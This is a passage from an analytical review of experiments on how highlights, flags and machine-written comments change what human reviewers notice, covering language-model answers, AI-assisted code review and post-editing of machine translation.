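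Misplaced highlights can also make a text harder to understand, and reviewers need to understand it to catch errors in its reasoning. Human Factors International describes a 1997 experiment by Silvers and Kreiner where students who read a text with inappropriate highlighting scored lower on comprehension than students who read it without highlighting. Knowing about the problem beforehand did not help them.

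### Claims in language-model answers

Chatbots run on language models, programs that generate fluent text that often contains false claims. Some displays highlight words the model generated with low confidence, and others highlight facts that support its answer. Unmarked claims look safe in the first kind of display but should look suspect in the second, although readers may assume that a well-highlighted answer has been checked throughout.

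Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, tested highlights that mark support for an answer. They had language models tag the key facts in a question and then the places in the answer that used them, and showed the tags as coloured highlights. Sixty-three students each judged whether ten answers were right, with up to two minutes per answer. The answers came from a pool of 120, half wrong, and dealt with arithmetic problems or questions about a passage. One group saw the highlights, and the control group saw the same answers without them.

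In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested highlights that signal doubt. They recruited 192 people without medical jobs, most of them graduates, to answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of prepared answers from a language model. Four of the prepared answers were wrong. A quarter of the participants saw each word shaded red according to how low a probability the model had assigned it, and another quarter saw plain text. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding. The researchers did not select answers for accurate shading, because they wanted to test the signals that current models produce.

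| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, plain text | 78.8% | 72.2% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, supporting facts highlighted | 84.5% | 54.8% |
| Villavicencio and colleagues, plain text | 82.7% | 48.3% |
| Villavicencio and colleagues, doubtful words highlighted | 88.6% | 42.7% |

In both experiments, people who saw highlights accepted more of the right answers and more of the wrong ones. This is surprising for the red shading, which was meant to prompt doubt. Villavicencio and colleagues found that it raised overall agreement with the model from 67.4 to 73.0 percent, a statistically significant increase, while the accuracy of people's final answers hardly changed (65.7 percent without shading, 64.8 percent with it).

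Signal detection theory can help describe the change if we treat a wrong answer as the target. By a rough calculation from the group averages, the red shading raised the criterion (c) from 0.5 to 0.7 but barely changed sensitivity (d′), which was 0.9 without shading and 1.0 with it. People became more reluctant to call an answer wrong, but no worse at telling wrong answers from right ones. With the supporting facts highlighted, c rose from 0.1 to 0.4 and d′ fell from 1.4 to 1.1, so those students may also have checked less well. They took 47 seconds per answer, compared with 62 for students without highlights.

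Nguyen and colleagues argue that such highlights would still raise overall accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. By their figures, highlights raise accuracy once about 75 percent of the answers are right. If 10 out of 100 answers were wrong, students would judge about 82 of the 100 correctly with highlights and 78 without. But they would catch only five or six of the 10 wrong answers with highlights, compared with seven without. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of success if the purpose of the review is to find errors.

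Neither team analyzed wrong answers separately by whether the false claim was highlighted. Their results can't show narrowing as Galletta's and Vertanen and Kristensson's can, because the marked words, the unmarked words or the general look of the answer may have misled people. A direct test would show three groups the same false claim, highlighted for the first, unmarked in an answer with other highlights for the second, and in an answer with no highlights for the third.

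There is only indirect evidence that readers take unmarked claims as verified. One participant in the study by Villavicencio and colleagues wanted to double-check when many words were red, which suggests that an answer with little red would have seemed safer. Trusting such an answer would be a mistake when the model is confidently wrong, as language models often are. Villavicencio and colleagues describe the shading as giving "local reassurance". But people who saw the shading did not follow links or search the web significantly less than people with plain text, so they hadn't stopped checking.

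Another display in the same experiment did reduce outside checking. It broke each answer into a diagram of separate arguments, each with its own uncertainty score. People followed links for 32 percent of questions with the diagram and 56 percent with plain text, and their web searches fell from 34 to 25 percent. People who saw the diagram agreed with the model no more often than the plain-text group, but they seem to have used the scores instead of looking things up. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model made people worse at detecting its wrong answers.

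Accurate flags may also increase trust in the text around them. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), people trusted a model more, and found its answers easier to check, when colours showed a factuality score for every phrase. Some who had rated the model's accuracy as low trusted it more after seeing the scores correctly flag its errors. These ratings don't measure how many errors people caught, but if catching one error makes the whole answer seem more trustworthy, readers may search less carefully for others.

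Highlights can also make people less accepting. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites an experiment in which marking the uncertain parts of a model's output made people rely less on its wrong answers but also reject more of its right ones.

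## Code reviewers who start from a machine-written review

Before a change goes into a program, another developer usually reads the code and comments on anything that needs fixing. Language models can now write these comments first. The human reviewer then starts from a finished review, with comments attached to particular lines, and decides which to keep, reword or delete, and what to add.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how starting from a machine-written review changes the final review. Their 29 participants had all worked as professional developers and had programmed for 11.4 years on average. They reviewed six small programs, including a maze generator and a to-do list, each in a Java and a Python version of 75 to 528 lines. The researchers planted 48 issues in the 12 versions. Some were logic bugs, but most were problems that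 make code harder to maintain, such as duplicated code or documentation that doesn't match the code. The researchers avoided obvious bugs, such as those that crash the program.

Each developer reviewed up to three programs, each under a different condition. In the manual condition, they had no help. In another, they started from a review by GPT-4, which was then the language model behind the paid version of ChatGPT. In the last, they started from a complete review, which simulated a perfect tool by pointing out every planted issue and nothing else. The researchers wrote the complete review and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told developers it was automatic. The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 per condition, with the same mix of programs in each.

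| | Manual | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review (mean) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues kept (mean) | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Distinct lines with comments, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
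| Confidence from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

### What reviewers kept and what they added

Developers who started from a review written by GPT-4 kept most of it. Tufano and colleagues report the share as 89 percent, but the averages in the table give 81 percent. The figures probably differ because Tufano and colleagues calculated a percentage for each review and then averaged the percentages, which gave short reviews as much weight as long ones.

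The researchers take the high share of comments kept as a sign that developers found them valid, but they did not count false flags independently, so some of the kept comments may be commission errors. Still, developers did not accept everything blindly, since they dropped about one in five of GPT-4's issues and almost none from the complete review.

If we subtract the kept issues from the totals, developers who started from GPT-4's review added 4.7 issues of their own, compared with 7.7 in manual reviews. This gap is not good evidence that the machine-written review narrowed what they noticed, because they could not add issues that were already on its list.

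The complete review allows a fairer comparison because it listed only the planted issues, an average of four per program. Developers working manually found about half of those, so roughly 5.7 of their 7.7 issues were other problems. Developers who started from the complete review added 5.6 other problems. Starting with a list of correct comments therefore seems to have made almost no difference to how many other problems developers reported. The calculation is approximate because it treats a median as a mean, and it doesn't show whether the other problems were worth reporting.

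Tufano and colleagues conclude that developers who started from GPT-4's review concentrated mostly on the places it had already marked. They base this largely on where the developers' comments fell. Reviews that started from GPT-4's comments covered 371 distinct lines in total, 23 percent fewer than the manual reviews.

The number of lines covered by a single review hardly differed between conditions, though reviews of the same program resembled each other more. Some of that similarity is automatic, because two developers who both keep most of the same list will comment on the same lines, even if each reads the rest of the program as carefully as ever. GPT-4 also led people to lines that others had passed over, since 181 of the 371 lines drew no comment in either of the other conditions.

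The loss of variety could still hurt a team. For one of the Java programs, the researchers mapped where three developers in each condition commented. In the manual reviews, eight issues were in places where only one of the three had commented. With GPT-4's review, three were. Teams use several reviewers partly because each notices different things, and they lose some of that benefit if everyone starts from the same list.

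### How many unflagged issues did reviewers find?

The planted issues offer a more direct test. GPT-4's reviews listed 42 percent of them on average, and the developers' final reviews contained a median of 50 percent, the same as in the manual condition. If developers kept every planted issue GPT-4 had listed, they found only another 8 percent themselves, or about 14 percent of the issues GPT-4 had missed. If they kept only 89 percent of the listed issues, as they did with other comments, they found about 22 percent of the missed ones.

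Developers working manually found about half of the planted issues. If they found flagged and unflagged issues equally often, the narrowing would be about 36 points (50 minus 14), more than three times the 11-point loss in the experiment on underlined speech transcripts.

But the issues that GPT-4 missed may have been harder for people to find too, and the size of the narrowing depends heavily on how much harder they were. When overall detection is the same with and without flags, the net-change formula gives zero, so any gain on flagged issues must equal the loss on unflagged ones. The next table shows what follows from different guesses about how easy the flagged issues were, assuming that developers kept every planted issue GPT-4 listed.

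| Flagged issues found without help | Unflagged issues found without help | Narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 36 points |
| 70% | 36% | 22 points |
| 90% | 21% | 7 points |
| 100% | 14% | none |

On these assumptions, narrowing disappears only if developers would have found every flagged issue without help, which seems unlikely. Some of the errors GPT-4 missed weren't subtle. One was in a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16, which an experienced developer who read the line could well catch.

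The calculation is also weak because it mixes a mean (42 percent) with a median (50 percent). Each program contained only one to seven planted issues, so finding or missing one could change a review's score a lot. A review of the Java maze generator, which had one planted issue, could only score 0 or 100 percent. If the mean in the GPT-4 condition was 60 percent, developers found 31 percent of the unflagged issues instead of 14 percent.

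Tufano and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the individual issues, which avoids this problem. The estimated effect of GPT-4's review on the odds of finding a planted issue is almost exactly zero, but the margin of error is wide. The true odds could be anywhere from half to twice those in manual review. If developers found 50 percent of the issues in manual review, they would find roughly 33 to 66 percent with GPT-4's help. At the top of that range, they would have found about 41 percent of the unflagged issues, and narrowing would be only 9 points even if all issues were equally hard. So substantial narrowing is the best guess, but the experiment can't rule out a small effect.

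The researchers' data could settle more of this, because they published their materials, including the list of planted issues and the reviews they supplied, and scored each planted issue separately. Someone could therefore compare how often developers found the issues that GPT-4 missed, with and without its review. The article does not report this comparison, which would rest on roughly 28 issues, each seen by about two developers per condition. That should be enough to detect a fall from 50 to 14 percent, but not one of 10 percentage points.

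### Severity, time and confidence

The extra issues in the GPT-4 condition were mostly minor. Two developers from outside the experiment rated severity from 1 (no need to fix before approval) to 3 (a showstopper). The planted issues averaged 2.2, other issues found in manual review averaged 1.8, and other issues from GPT-4 averaged 1.6. One GPT-4 review comment described a method's logic as sound and suggested adding code comments to explain it. The two raters agreed only weakly, and the gap between 1.8 and 1.6 is small, so GPT-4's additions may have been only a little more trivial than those from manual review.

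More comments also mean more work for the author of the code. Final reviews averaged 28 sentences in the GPT-4 condition and 16 in the manual one, for about the same number of lines.

Reviewers didn't save time either. Reviews with a machine-written starting point took about 15 minutes longer on average, though the times varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. Even with the complete review, where every comment was correct, developers spent 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes when they wrote everything themselves. They didn't know the comments were correct, so they had to check each one against the code.

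The machine-written review barely changed developers' confidence. Those with the complete review usually submitted all the planted issues, and those without help submitted about half, yet both groups rated their confidence about midway between the midpoint and the top of a five-point scale. The ratings give little sign that developers felt the machine had already cleared the rest of the program, which might have made them more confident, but a single rating is a coarse measure.

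Tufano and colleagues recommend a review-first display, in which developers finish their own review before they look at the machine's. They expect this to uncover additional problems but not to save time. This is a reasonable inference from their results, but they did not test it. Developers might review less thoroughly if they know the machine's review will follow, like the mammogram readers who examined less of an image because they knew that marks would follow.

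The experiment has other limits. Participants reviewed small, complete programs they had never seen, whereas developers normally review changes to a large codebase they know. Participants also had no time to learn how far they could trust the tool. In early 2024 the researchers used GPT-4, now an old model, and gave it only the code and a one-line request for a detailed review. They call their observations preliminary and ask for replications.

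### When one comment is already there

Comments from other people can also steer a reviewer. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) asked 85 developers to review one of two short Java changes. Each change contained three bugs, two of the same type and one of another. Some developers saw a comment, apparently from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two matching bugs, while the others saw no comment. Like a machine-generated flag, the human-written comment directed reviewers to a particular problem. Both groups looked for the same unflagged bugs, so the experiment can test whether pointing out one bug narrows what reviewers notice.

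In one change, the comment was about a missing check for null values, which crash a Java program that tries to use them. Reviewers seldom look for this when the value comes from another part of the program, because they assume that part has already checked it. In the other, the comment was about a corner case, an unusual input that the code handled wrongly.

| Unflagged bug | Found with comment | Found without comment |
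|---|---|---|
| Comment on a null check: second bug of that type | 62% | 12% |
| Comment on a null check: bug of another type | 67% | 82% |
| Comment on a corner case: second bug of that type | 45% | 32% |
| Comment on a corner case: bug of another type | 59% | 64% |

Only the first row shows a statistically significant difference. A comment on a bug that reviewers normally overlook made them far more likely to find another like it. The mammogram experiments could not show whether dealing with one flagged error makes a reviewer more alert to similar ones. Here it did, at least when reviewers would not otherwise have thought of that type of error. The comment on a corner case had much less effect, presumably because most developers already look for corner cases.

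Spadini and colleagues expected the comment to distract people from bugs of the other type, but found no significant evidence that it did. They conclude that existing comments work as helpful reminders and that there is no reason to hide them. However, detection of the other type fell in both code changes. Across the two, 63 percent of developers with a comment found the bug of the other type, compared with 71 percent of those without. By a rough calculation, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 29 percentage points to a gain of 11, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a comment makes reviewers miss other bugs.

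Developers with a comment found 58 percent of unflagged bugs of both types combined, compared with 48 percent for developers without one. Reviewers can therefore miss more errors of one kind and still find more unflagged errors overall. Whether that is an improvement depends on which errors matter most.

This result doesn't contradict the one with GPT-4's reviews, because the tasks differ in ways that should matter. One comment on one bug leaves the review obviously unfinished, and developers were told to continue it and find as many defects as possible. A supplied review with nine issues already looks complete, and because it mixes many kinds of problem, it is less likely to remind the reader of one particular kind.

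Where code appears in a review affects whether people find its bugs, even without comments. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Fregnan and others in which 106 people reviewed changes spread over several files and were more likely to find bugs in the files they inspected first. If attention declines during a review, flags that send people to certain places first could make them miss some errors elsewhere, even if they eventually read everything.

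### Where reviewers look when code carries an AI label

Gaze recordings could show whether reviewers neglect unmarked code. The closest study so far used labels that gave the code's supposed origin instead of pointing to errors. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file. In two of the files, highlighted labels marked certain segments as generated by a fictional AI tool, though people had written all the code. Each segment was labelled for some participants and not for others, so differences in the code can't explain the results.

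Participants looked at the same code for longer when it had a label. The increase was negligible for short, simple segments and reached about 15 seconds, or 60 percent, for a 25-line segment. Their eye movements stayed the same length. Khojah and colleagues treat short eye movements as a sign of close, line-by-line reading, so they conclude that people spent more time on labelled code without reading it more thoroughly.

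That conclusion depends on how well the length of eye movements measures thoroughness. Someone who reads a function twice at the same pace makes eye movements of the same length, but has arguably checked it more thoroughly. The researchers cite work by Chandrika and others that found a correlation between time spent looking at faulty code and the number of bugs found. In their own study, the researchers put faults into the files but chose not to score whether participants detected them, so the results can't show whether the extra time helped participants find more faults.

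The analysis can't show whether reviewers' attention narrowed either, because it covers only the segments that carried a label for some participants, not the rest of each file. People may have taken the extra seconds from unlabelled code or reviewed for longer overall. An earlier eye-tracking study by Bertram and others did find that reviewers looked less at the code and more at its tests when they believed a machine had produced the change.

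Besides stating the code's origin, the label gave the prompt that had supposedly produced it, and 14 of the 32 participants said they used the prompt. Some went back and forth between the prompt and the code to check that they matched, which takes time whatever people think of AI. A plain highlight might therefore have held their attention for less time.

Reviewers' accounts of their own work may be unreliable. In the interviews, twenty participants said they had applied the same standards to all the code, but even they tended to give the labelled parts a quick extra look. The rest changed what they looked for in the labelled code. Those who trusted AI tended to look for poor style, while those who didn't looked for faulty logic. A mark can therefore influence which errors people search for as well as where they search, as the comment about null values also did.

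### AI code review in 2025 and 2026

Some companies, including the one that He and colleagues followed, now use automated reviewers in their ordinary work. The quality of their reviews is still uneven and depends on what the model knows about the code. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) found that models would be unreliable reviewers without human involvement. The models consistently performed better when given a description of the problem the code should solve, and results differed between sets of programs. GPT-4 had no such description in the experiment with planted issues, so its 42 percent coverage may understate what even that model could do.

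The telecoms company Ericsson reached a similar view when it built its own review tool. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson*, Ramesh, Bose and colleagues (2025) report that simple requests for a review worked poorly, and that giving the model the whole function around a changed line helped. Nine experienced developers then used the tool for 15 days. Four said it saved them time, and two used it regularly. Three said the reviews they were unhappy with focused on irrelevant areas, and two said they were factually wrong. These are the opinions of only nine people about small, older models. Ramesh and colleagues also mention a study of a commercial tool at another organisation, where machine-written reviews improved bug detection but made changes take longer to close because some suggestions were redundant or inaccurate.

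Newer models can find many more errors, although how many depends on which model wrote the code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which had no human participants, one model wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems and another reviewed each solution without running it. The reviewing model returned a final program, which the researchers then tested.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken |
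|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |

Claude Opus 4.7 fixed 79 percent of GPT-5.5's failed programs but only 30 percent of its own. These percentages measure repairs rather than coverage, since a reviewer could notice a bug and still fail to fix it, but they suggest that coverage depends on the code as much as on the tool. When a strong model has written the code, the remaining errors may be mostly ones that machine reviewers also miss. People would then have to find a larger share of the errors without a flag, and any narrowing of their attention would do more harm. Ten failed programs are too few to be sure of this.

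The last column matters as much for human reviewers. GPT-5.5 broke 13 working programs by Claude Opus 4.7 and repaired only three broken ones, so its review left the code worse. CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to criticise code, also sometimes produces hallucinated critiques. In an ordinary review a person could reject a bad change, but the students who followed Word's false suggestions show that people don't always do so.

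None of these newer studies repeats Tufano and colleagues' comparison of people reviewing the same code with and without a machine's comments. Higher coverage alone could change the outcome. If we take the study's figures at face value, GPT-4's coverage of 42 percent was exactly the break-even point. If a tool flagged 70 percent of issues, and developers still kept every real issue it flagged and found 14 percent of the others, overall detection would rise from 50 to about 74 percent. But developers might find fewer of the others if they relied more on such a tool.

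Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) say it is still unclear how far automated reviewers can recommend the improvements that a person would. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* compares human reviews with ChatGPT-4's to find out. Buyakofu, Singh and Bacchelli have invited Java developers to carry out two code reviews with an AI assistant that they can use as they see fit. Developers who decide when to consult the assistant may read more of the code beforehand than those who start from a finished review.

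## Translators editing text with highlighted errors

Professional translators often correct a machine's translation instead of starting from scratch, which is called post-editing. Some software highlights the words most likely to be wrong. For research on narrowing, post-editing has an advantage over code review because translators change the text directly, so comparing the machine's version with the finished one shows exactly what they changed inside and outside the highlights.

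In *QE4PE*, a study by Gabriele Sarti and colleagues, 24 professional translators corrected machine translations of the same English texts, half of them into Italian and half into Dutch. They edited 51 short documents with about 6,800 words in all, split evenly between medical abstracts and social media posts. In each language, three translators worked under each of four conditions:

- no highlights
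- highlights from a trained model, XCOMET, which learned from errors that people had marked in other translations
- highlights from the translation model's own uncertainty, on words whose probability varied most when the researchers ran the model ten times with random parts of it switched off
- consensus highlights, on words that at least two of three other translators had changed when they edited the same text

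The researchers treated the consensus highlights as the best that software could achieve. Highlights covered 12 to 20 percent of the text, depending on the language and the highlighting method. The translators didn't know which kind of highlights they had.

The automatic highlights often marked different text from the consensus highlights. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the consensus, the trained model scored 0.16 for Italian and 0.19 for Dutch, and the uncertainty method scored 0.23 and 0.31. But individual translators scored only 0.53 and 0.55, even though their own edits had helped to form the consensus. Professionals evidently disagree a lot about what needs changing, so they may also disagree about whether a highlight is correct.

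### Edits inside and outside the highlights

*QE4PE* measures how editing relates to the highlights character by character. P(E|H) is the share of highlighted characters that translators changed, and P(E|¬H) is the share of unhighlighted characters that they changed. Dividing one by the other gives a ratio:

ΛE = P(E|H) / P(E|¬H)

A ΛE of 4 means translators were four times as likely to change a highlighted character as an unhighlighted one. With highlights on the screen, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.6.

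P(E|H), the share of highlighted text that editors change, will be well below 100 percent even for good highlights. For example, to change the Italian word for a male translator, "traduttore", into the word for a female one, "traduttrice", an editor replaces only the ending, so the rest of the highlighted word counts as unedited.

A high ratio may only mean that the highlights fall on text that needs changing anyway. To check this, the researchers *projected* each set of highlights onto the same text as edited by translators who had worked without highlights, then counted the edits inside and outside the highlighted parts. These counts give baselines for highlighted and unhighlighted text, much like bF and bU in the net-change formula, except that they count edits instead of errors found.

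Italian translators who were not shown the consensus highlights were 6.0 times as likely to change the text those highlights covered as they were to change other text. For Italian translators who saw the highlights, the ratio was lower, at 4.6. In Dutch, the ratio was higher among translators who saw the highlights (4.3) than among those who did not (2.6). Randomly placed highlights had projected ratios of only 1.1 to 1.2, so all the real highlights were better than chance at marking text that translators would change anyway.

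The ratio can rise because translators edit more inside the highlights or because they edit less outside them, and only the second is a sign of narrowing. The main results table in *QE4PE* doesn't list the edit rate outside the highlights, but dividing P(E|H) by ΛE gives it. This rate is 0.06 (0.26 / 4.33) for Dutch translators who saw consensus highlights and 0.11 (0.28 / 2.55) for those who worked without highlights. The next table gives this rate for all the highlights.

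| | Changed inside, highlights hidden | Changed inside, highlights shown | Changed outside, highlights hidden | Changed outside, highlights shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, consensus | 18% | 37% | 3% | 8% |
| Italian, trained model | 14% | 28% | 4% | 14% |
| Italian, uncertainty | 11% | 25% | 4% | 11% |
| Dutch, consensus | 28% | 26% | 11% | 6% |
| Dutch, trained model | 28% | 24% | 12% | 7% |
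| Dutch, uncertainty | 22% | 20% | 12% | 8% |

In the Dutch figures, the highlights seem to have narrowed translators' editing, since those who could see them changed much less of the unhighlighted text and no more of the highlighted text. In 1,000 characters of text, 200 of them in consensus highlights, translators who couldn't see the highlights changed about 56 characters inside them and 88 outside. Those who could see them changed 52 inside and 48 outside.

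In *QE4PE*, the share of Dutch edits that fell inside the highlights reached half only with the consensus highlights. With the automatic highlights, it was about a third. The paper's description of these edits as falling mainly on highlighted text is therefore too strong.

In Italian, translators who saw highlights made more changes throughout the text than those who didn't, and at least twice as many outside the highlights. Perhaps the highlights made the whole translation look unreliable, so people checked all of it more critically. If so, flags can widen a reviewer's attention as well as narrow it.

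The drop in edits outside the highlights also depended on the type of text. In social media posts, Dutch translators who saw no highlights changed 15 to 17 percent of this text, while those who saw them changed 7 to 11 percent. In medical abstracts the drop was smaller, from 8 or 9 percent to between 5 and 7. Informal posts leave more room for changes of taste, so some of the missing edits may have been unnecessary. In the posts, Dutch translators who saw highlights also changed less of the highlighted text, which suggests that part of the drop came from their editing less in general.

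### Three translators per condition

The researchers tried to make the groups comparable by giving each one a fast, an average and a slow translator. But translators who work at the same speed can still differ greatly in how much text they change. Of the three Dutch translators who worked without highlights, one changed about 5 percent of the text, another about 14 percent and the third about 26 percent.

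*QE4PE* breaks down its data by translator speed, so we can see how much this one heavy editor affects the result. For each speed group, the next table compares the one translator who worked without highlights with the average of the three who had them. The figures are approximate because they were calculated backwards from rounded averages.

| | Unhighlighted text changed by the translator without highlights | Unhighlighted text changed by translators with highlights |
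|---|---|---|
| Italian, fast | 3% | 5% |
| Italian, average | 7% | 15% |
| Italian, slow | 2% | 14% |
| Dutch, fast | 3% | 3% |
| Dutch, average | 23% | 8% |
| Dutch, slow | 11% | 12% |

The whole Dutch decline in changes to unhighlighted text comes from the average-speed group. Fast and slow translators changed about as much of this text with highlights as without. If the one average-speed translator who worked without highlights had been a lighter editor, the sign of narrowing could have disappeared. In the questionnaire before the study, this translator described machine translation as often wrong, but so did some of those who later got highlights.

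The increase in Italian is more consistent, since it appears at all three speeds. But it still depends on a comparison with three people who worked without highlights and may have been light editors. Overall, they changed 5 percent of the text, while the Dutch translators without highlights changed 14 percent. With highlights, the groups in both languages changed between 9 and 16 percent. Italian and Dutch translators may therefore seem to have reacted in opposite ways mostly because the two comparison groups were so different.

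In the researchers' statistical model, highlights significantly increased editing in Italian but had no significant effect in Dutch. They suggest that cultural factors may explain this difference, and say it was consistent across all the translators. The breakdown by speed doesn't support the claim of consistency for Dutch.

Having 325 passages to edit gives a better estimate of how much each translator tends to change, but doesn't show how another translator would have behaved. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), which compares translation systems and groups of editors, reports that professional translators left 131 machine errors unchanged, about 37 percent of those in their texts, while experts in language technology left 68, or about 19 percent. In a study of highlights with only a few people per group, a difference like this between editors could easily be mistaken for an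 effect of the highlights.

### The later task without highlights

The researchers had planned a check for whether the groups differed regardless of the highlights. After the main task, all the translators edited eight more documents, about 1,100 words in total, without highlights. If the Dutch translators who had worked without highlights still made more changes than the others, they probably edited more heavily in general. If all the groups changed about the same amount, the highlights more likely caused the earlier difference.

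*QE4PE* gives only editing speeds for this task, not how much each group changed, so the question remains open. The researchers have released their data, and anyone could make the comparison. Before the main task, everyone edited a few documents with highlights from the trained model, and those edits could also show whether some groups edited more than others under the same conditions.

Neither check would be perfect. After two weeks with highlights, translators may keep habits they formed, such as skimming the text in between, even once the highlights are gone. If all groups edit similarly in the later task, those who had highlights may always have edited that way, or everyone may have returned to their usual habits. Comparing each translator's edits before, during and after the main task would help, ideally with more translators.

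Editing speed depended a lot on the individual translator. Those who were fast at the start stayed fast, whichever highlights they had. Among translators who had highlights, two thirds worked more slowly with them than without them on medical texts, and some took twice as long. On social media posts, two thirds worked faster with highlights, some up to three times as fast. The documents differed between the tasks, which may explain part of these changes in speed. The researchers suggest that highlights in medical texts led translators to check technical terms, while problems of style in the posts were quick to fix.

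It is also unclear whether highlights saved time in Italian. The article reports that they made Italian translators significantly faster, but the model of editing time in its appendix has positive coefficients for Italian with highlights, which points to slower editing.

### Errors left after editing

If translators made fewer edits outside the highlights, that would matter most if they missed errors there. To measure quality, the researchers had six other translators in each language mark the errors in a random sample of 148 passages, in the raw machine translation and after editing. The table shows the average number of errors in each version.

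| | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Raw machine translation | 150 | 134 |
| Edited without highlights | 98 | 101 |
| Edited with consensus highlights | 44 | 120 |
| Edited with the trained model's highlights | 99 | 134 |
| Edited with uncertainty highlights | 119 | 84 |

Italian translators with automatic highlights changed 2.5 to 3 times as much text as those without, but left at least as many errors. Many of the extra changes must have been matters of taste or introduced new errors.

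The error counts don't show whether highlights led Dutch translators to neglect the rest of the text and leave more errors there. Translators with consensus highlights or highlights from the trained model left more errors overall than translators without highlights, but those with uncertainty highlights left fewer. With the trained model, most of the difference was in style, which is hard to judge consistently. Accuracy errors, such as mistranslations and omissions, numbered 51 without highlights and between 53 and 63 with them. That is a small difference for groups of three translators, and the counts don't separate highlighted errors from unhighlighted ones.

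The consensus highlights seem to have helped a great deal in Italian, where translators who had them left less than half as many errors as those without highlights. In Dutch, translators with the consensus highlights left more errors than those without. The same method of highlighting is unlikely to be so useful in one language and harmful in the other, so differences between individual translators probably account for much of this contrast as well.

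### Planted errors

To get clearer evidence on serious errors, the researchers planted 13 in the machine translations before producing the highlights. They swapped numbers, corrupted acronyms and reversed the meaning of statements. Translators without highlights corrected 44 percent of these errors, while those with highlights corrected 60 to 63 percent, depending on the type of highlight. *QE4PE* describes this as 16 to 20 percent more, but the difference is in percentage points. The relative increase is more than a third.

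The appendix lists which planted errors were highlighted, so it allows a direct but very small test for narrowing. The next table compares the same errors with and without the trained model's highlights. Each percentage averages the results of six translators, three per language.

| Planted errors | Number | Corrected without highlights | Corrected with the trained model's highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
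| Highlighted in both languages | 6 | 61% | 78% |
| Highlighted in one language | 4 | 21% | 52% |
| Highlighted in neither | 3 | 39% | 36% |

The correction rate rose by about 17 points for errors highlighted in both languages and fell by 3 points for errors without any highlight. That drop indicates almost no narrowing of attention, but only three errors had no highlight, which is too few to support a general conclusion, and results for them varied widely. All six translators who worked without highlights corrected one of the three, a piece of added text, but only three of the six who saw the trained model's highlights did. With so few people, even that difference could be chance.

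Translators with highlights did better on the other two unhighlighted errors, both corrupted acronyms. Nobody without highlights corrected one of these acronyms, but a quarter of those with the trained model's highlights did. In Italian, another corrupted acronym in the same passage was highlighted, which may have led translators to look at both. Similarly, the consensus highlights left out the same acronym in both languages but included its neighbour in Dutch, and 58 percent of translators corrected the unhighlighted one. In code review, the comment on null checks also helped developers find a second bug of the same type.

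The uncertainty method highlighted all 13 planted errors in both languages, so there were no unhighlighted ones to test whether highlights narrow translators' attention. Such complete coverage is unlikely in ordinary use. The translation model may have been so uncertain about the planted words because they were not its own output.

Even with complete highlight coverage, translators corrected only 60 percent of these errors. One error turned "No significant differences were found" into a statement that there were significant differences. Half of the translators without highlights restored the negative, compared with a third of those who saw uncertainty highlights on the error. The sentence reads well without the negative, so a translator has to compare it with the English to see what is wrong. With so many highlights on correct text, a translator can easily check a highlighted phrase, find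 nothing odd and move on.

### What translators thought of the highlights

Of the 18 translators who had highlights, 12 disagreed that the highlights had influenced their editing, five were neutral and one agreed. Only three agreed that the highlights had helped them spot errors they would otherwise have missed, although translators with highlights corrected considerably more of the planted errors than those without.

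The translators may have misjudged their own editing. Someone who looks twice at a highlighted number and corrects it may feel that she would have caught it anyway. But their answers are also consistent with the groups having differed from the start, in which case most of the translators may have edited much as they always do. The questionnaire can't show which explanation is right, and it included no question about whether they had read the unhighlighted text less carefully.

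The translators' comments give some reason to expect that the highlights did little to narrow their attention. One called the highlights "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". Some said they ignored the highlights and checked every sentence after noticing errors that weren't highlighted. These were experienced editors with no reason to assume that unhighlighted text was correct. Seeing the highlighting fail probably protected them from focusing too narrowly, as less reliable cues protected people searching for military targets.

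The consensus highlights were no more popular. Only one of the six translators who worked with them said the highlights made editing faster and easier. Translators may not like highlights any better when they are more accurate, especially if they already check every sentence against the original.

### How accurate do highlights need to be?

In *Investigating the Helpfulness of Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Machine Translation Output*, Shenoy, Herbig and colleagues (2021) reached a more optimistic conclusion about accuracy. They asked 16 professional translators and one student to correct 32 machine-translated German passages from Wikipedia. Each participant worked with highlights at four levels of accuracy, measured by F1, a score that is high only if most highlighted words are wrong and most wrong words are highlighted. A real system produced the least accurate highlights,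 at 63.5 percent, and the researchers simulated the others, at 75, 85 and 95 percent.

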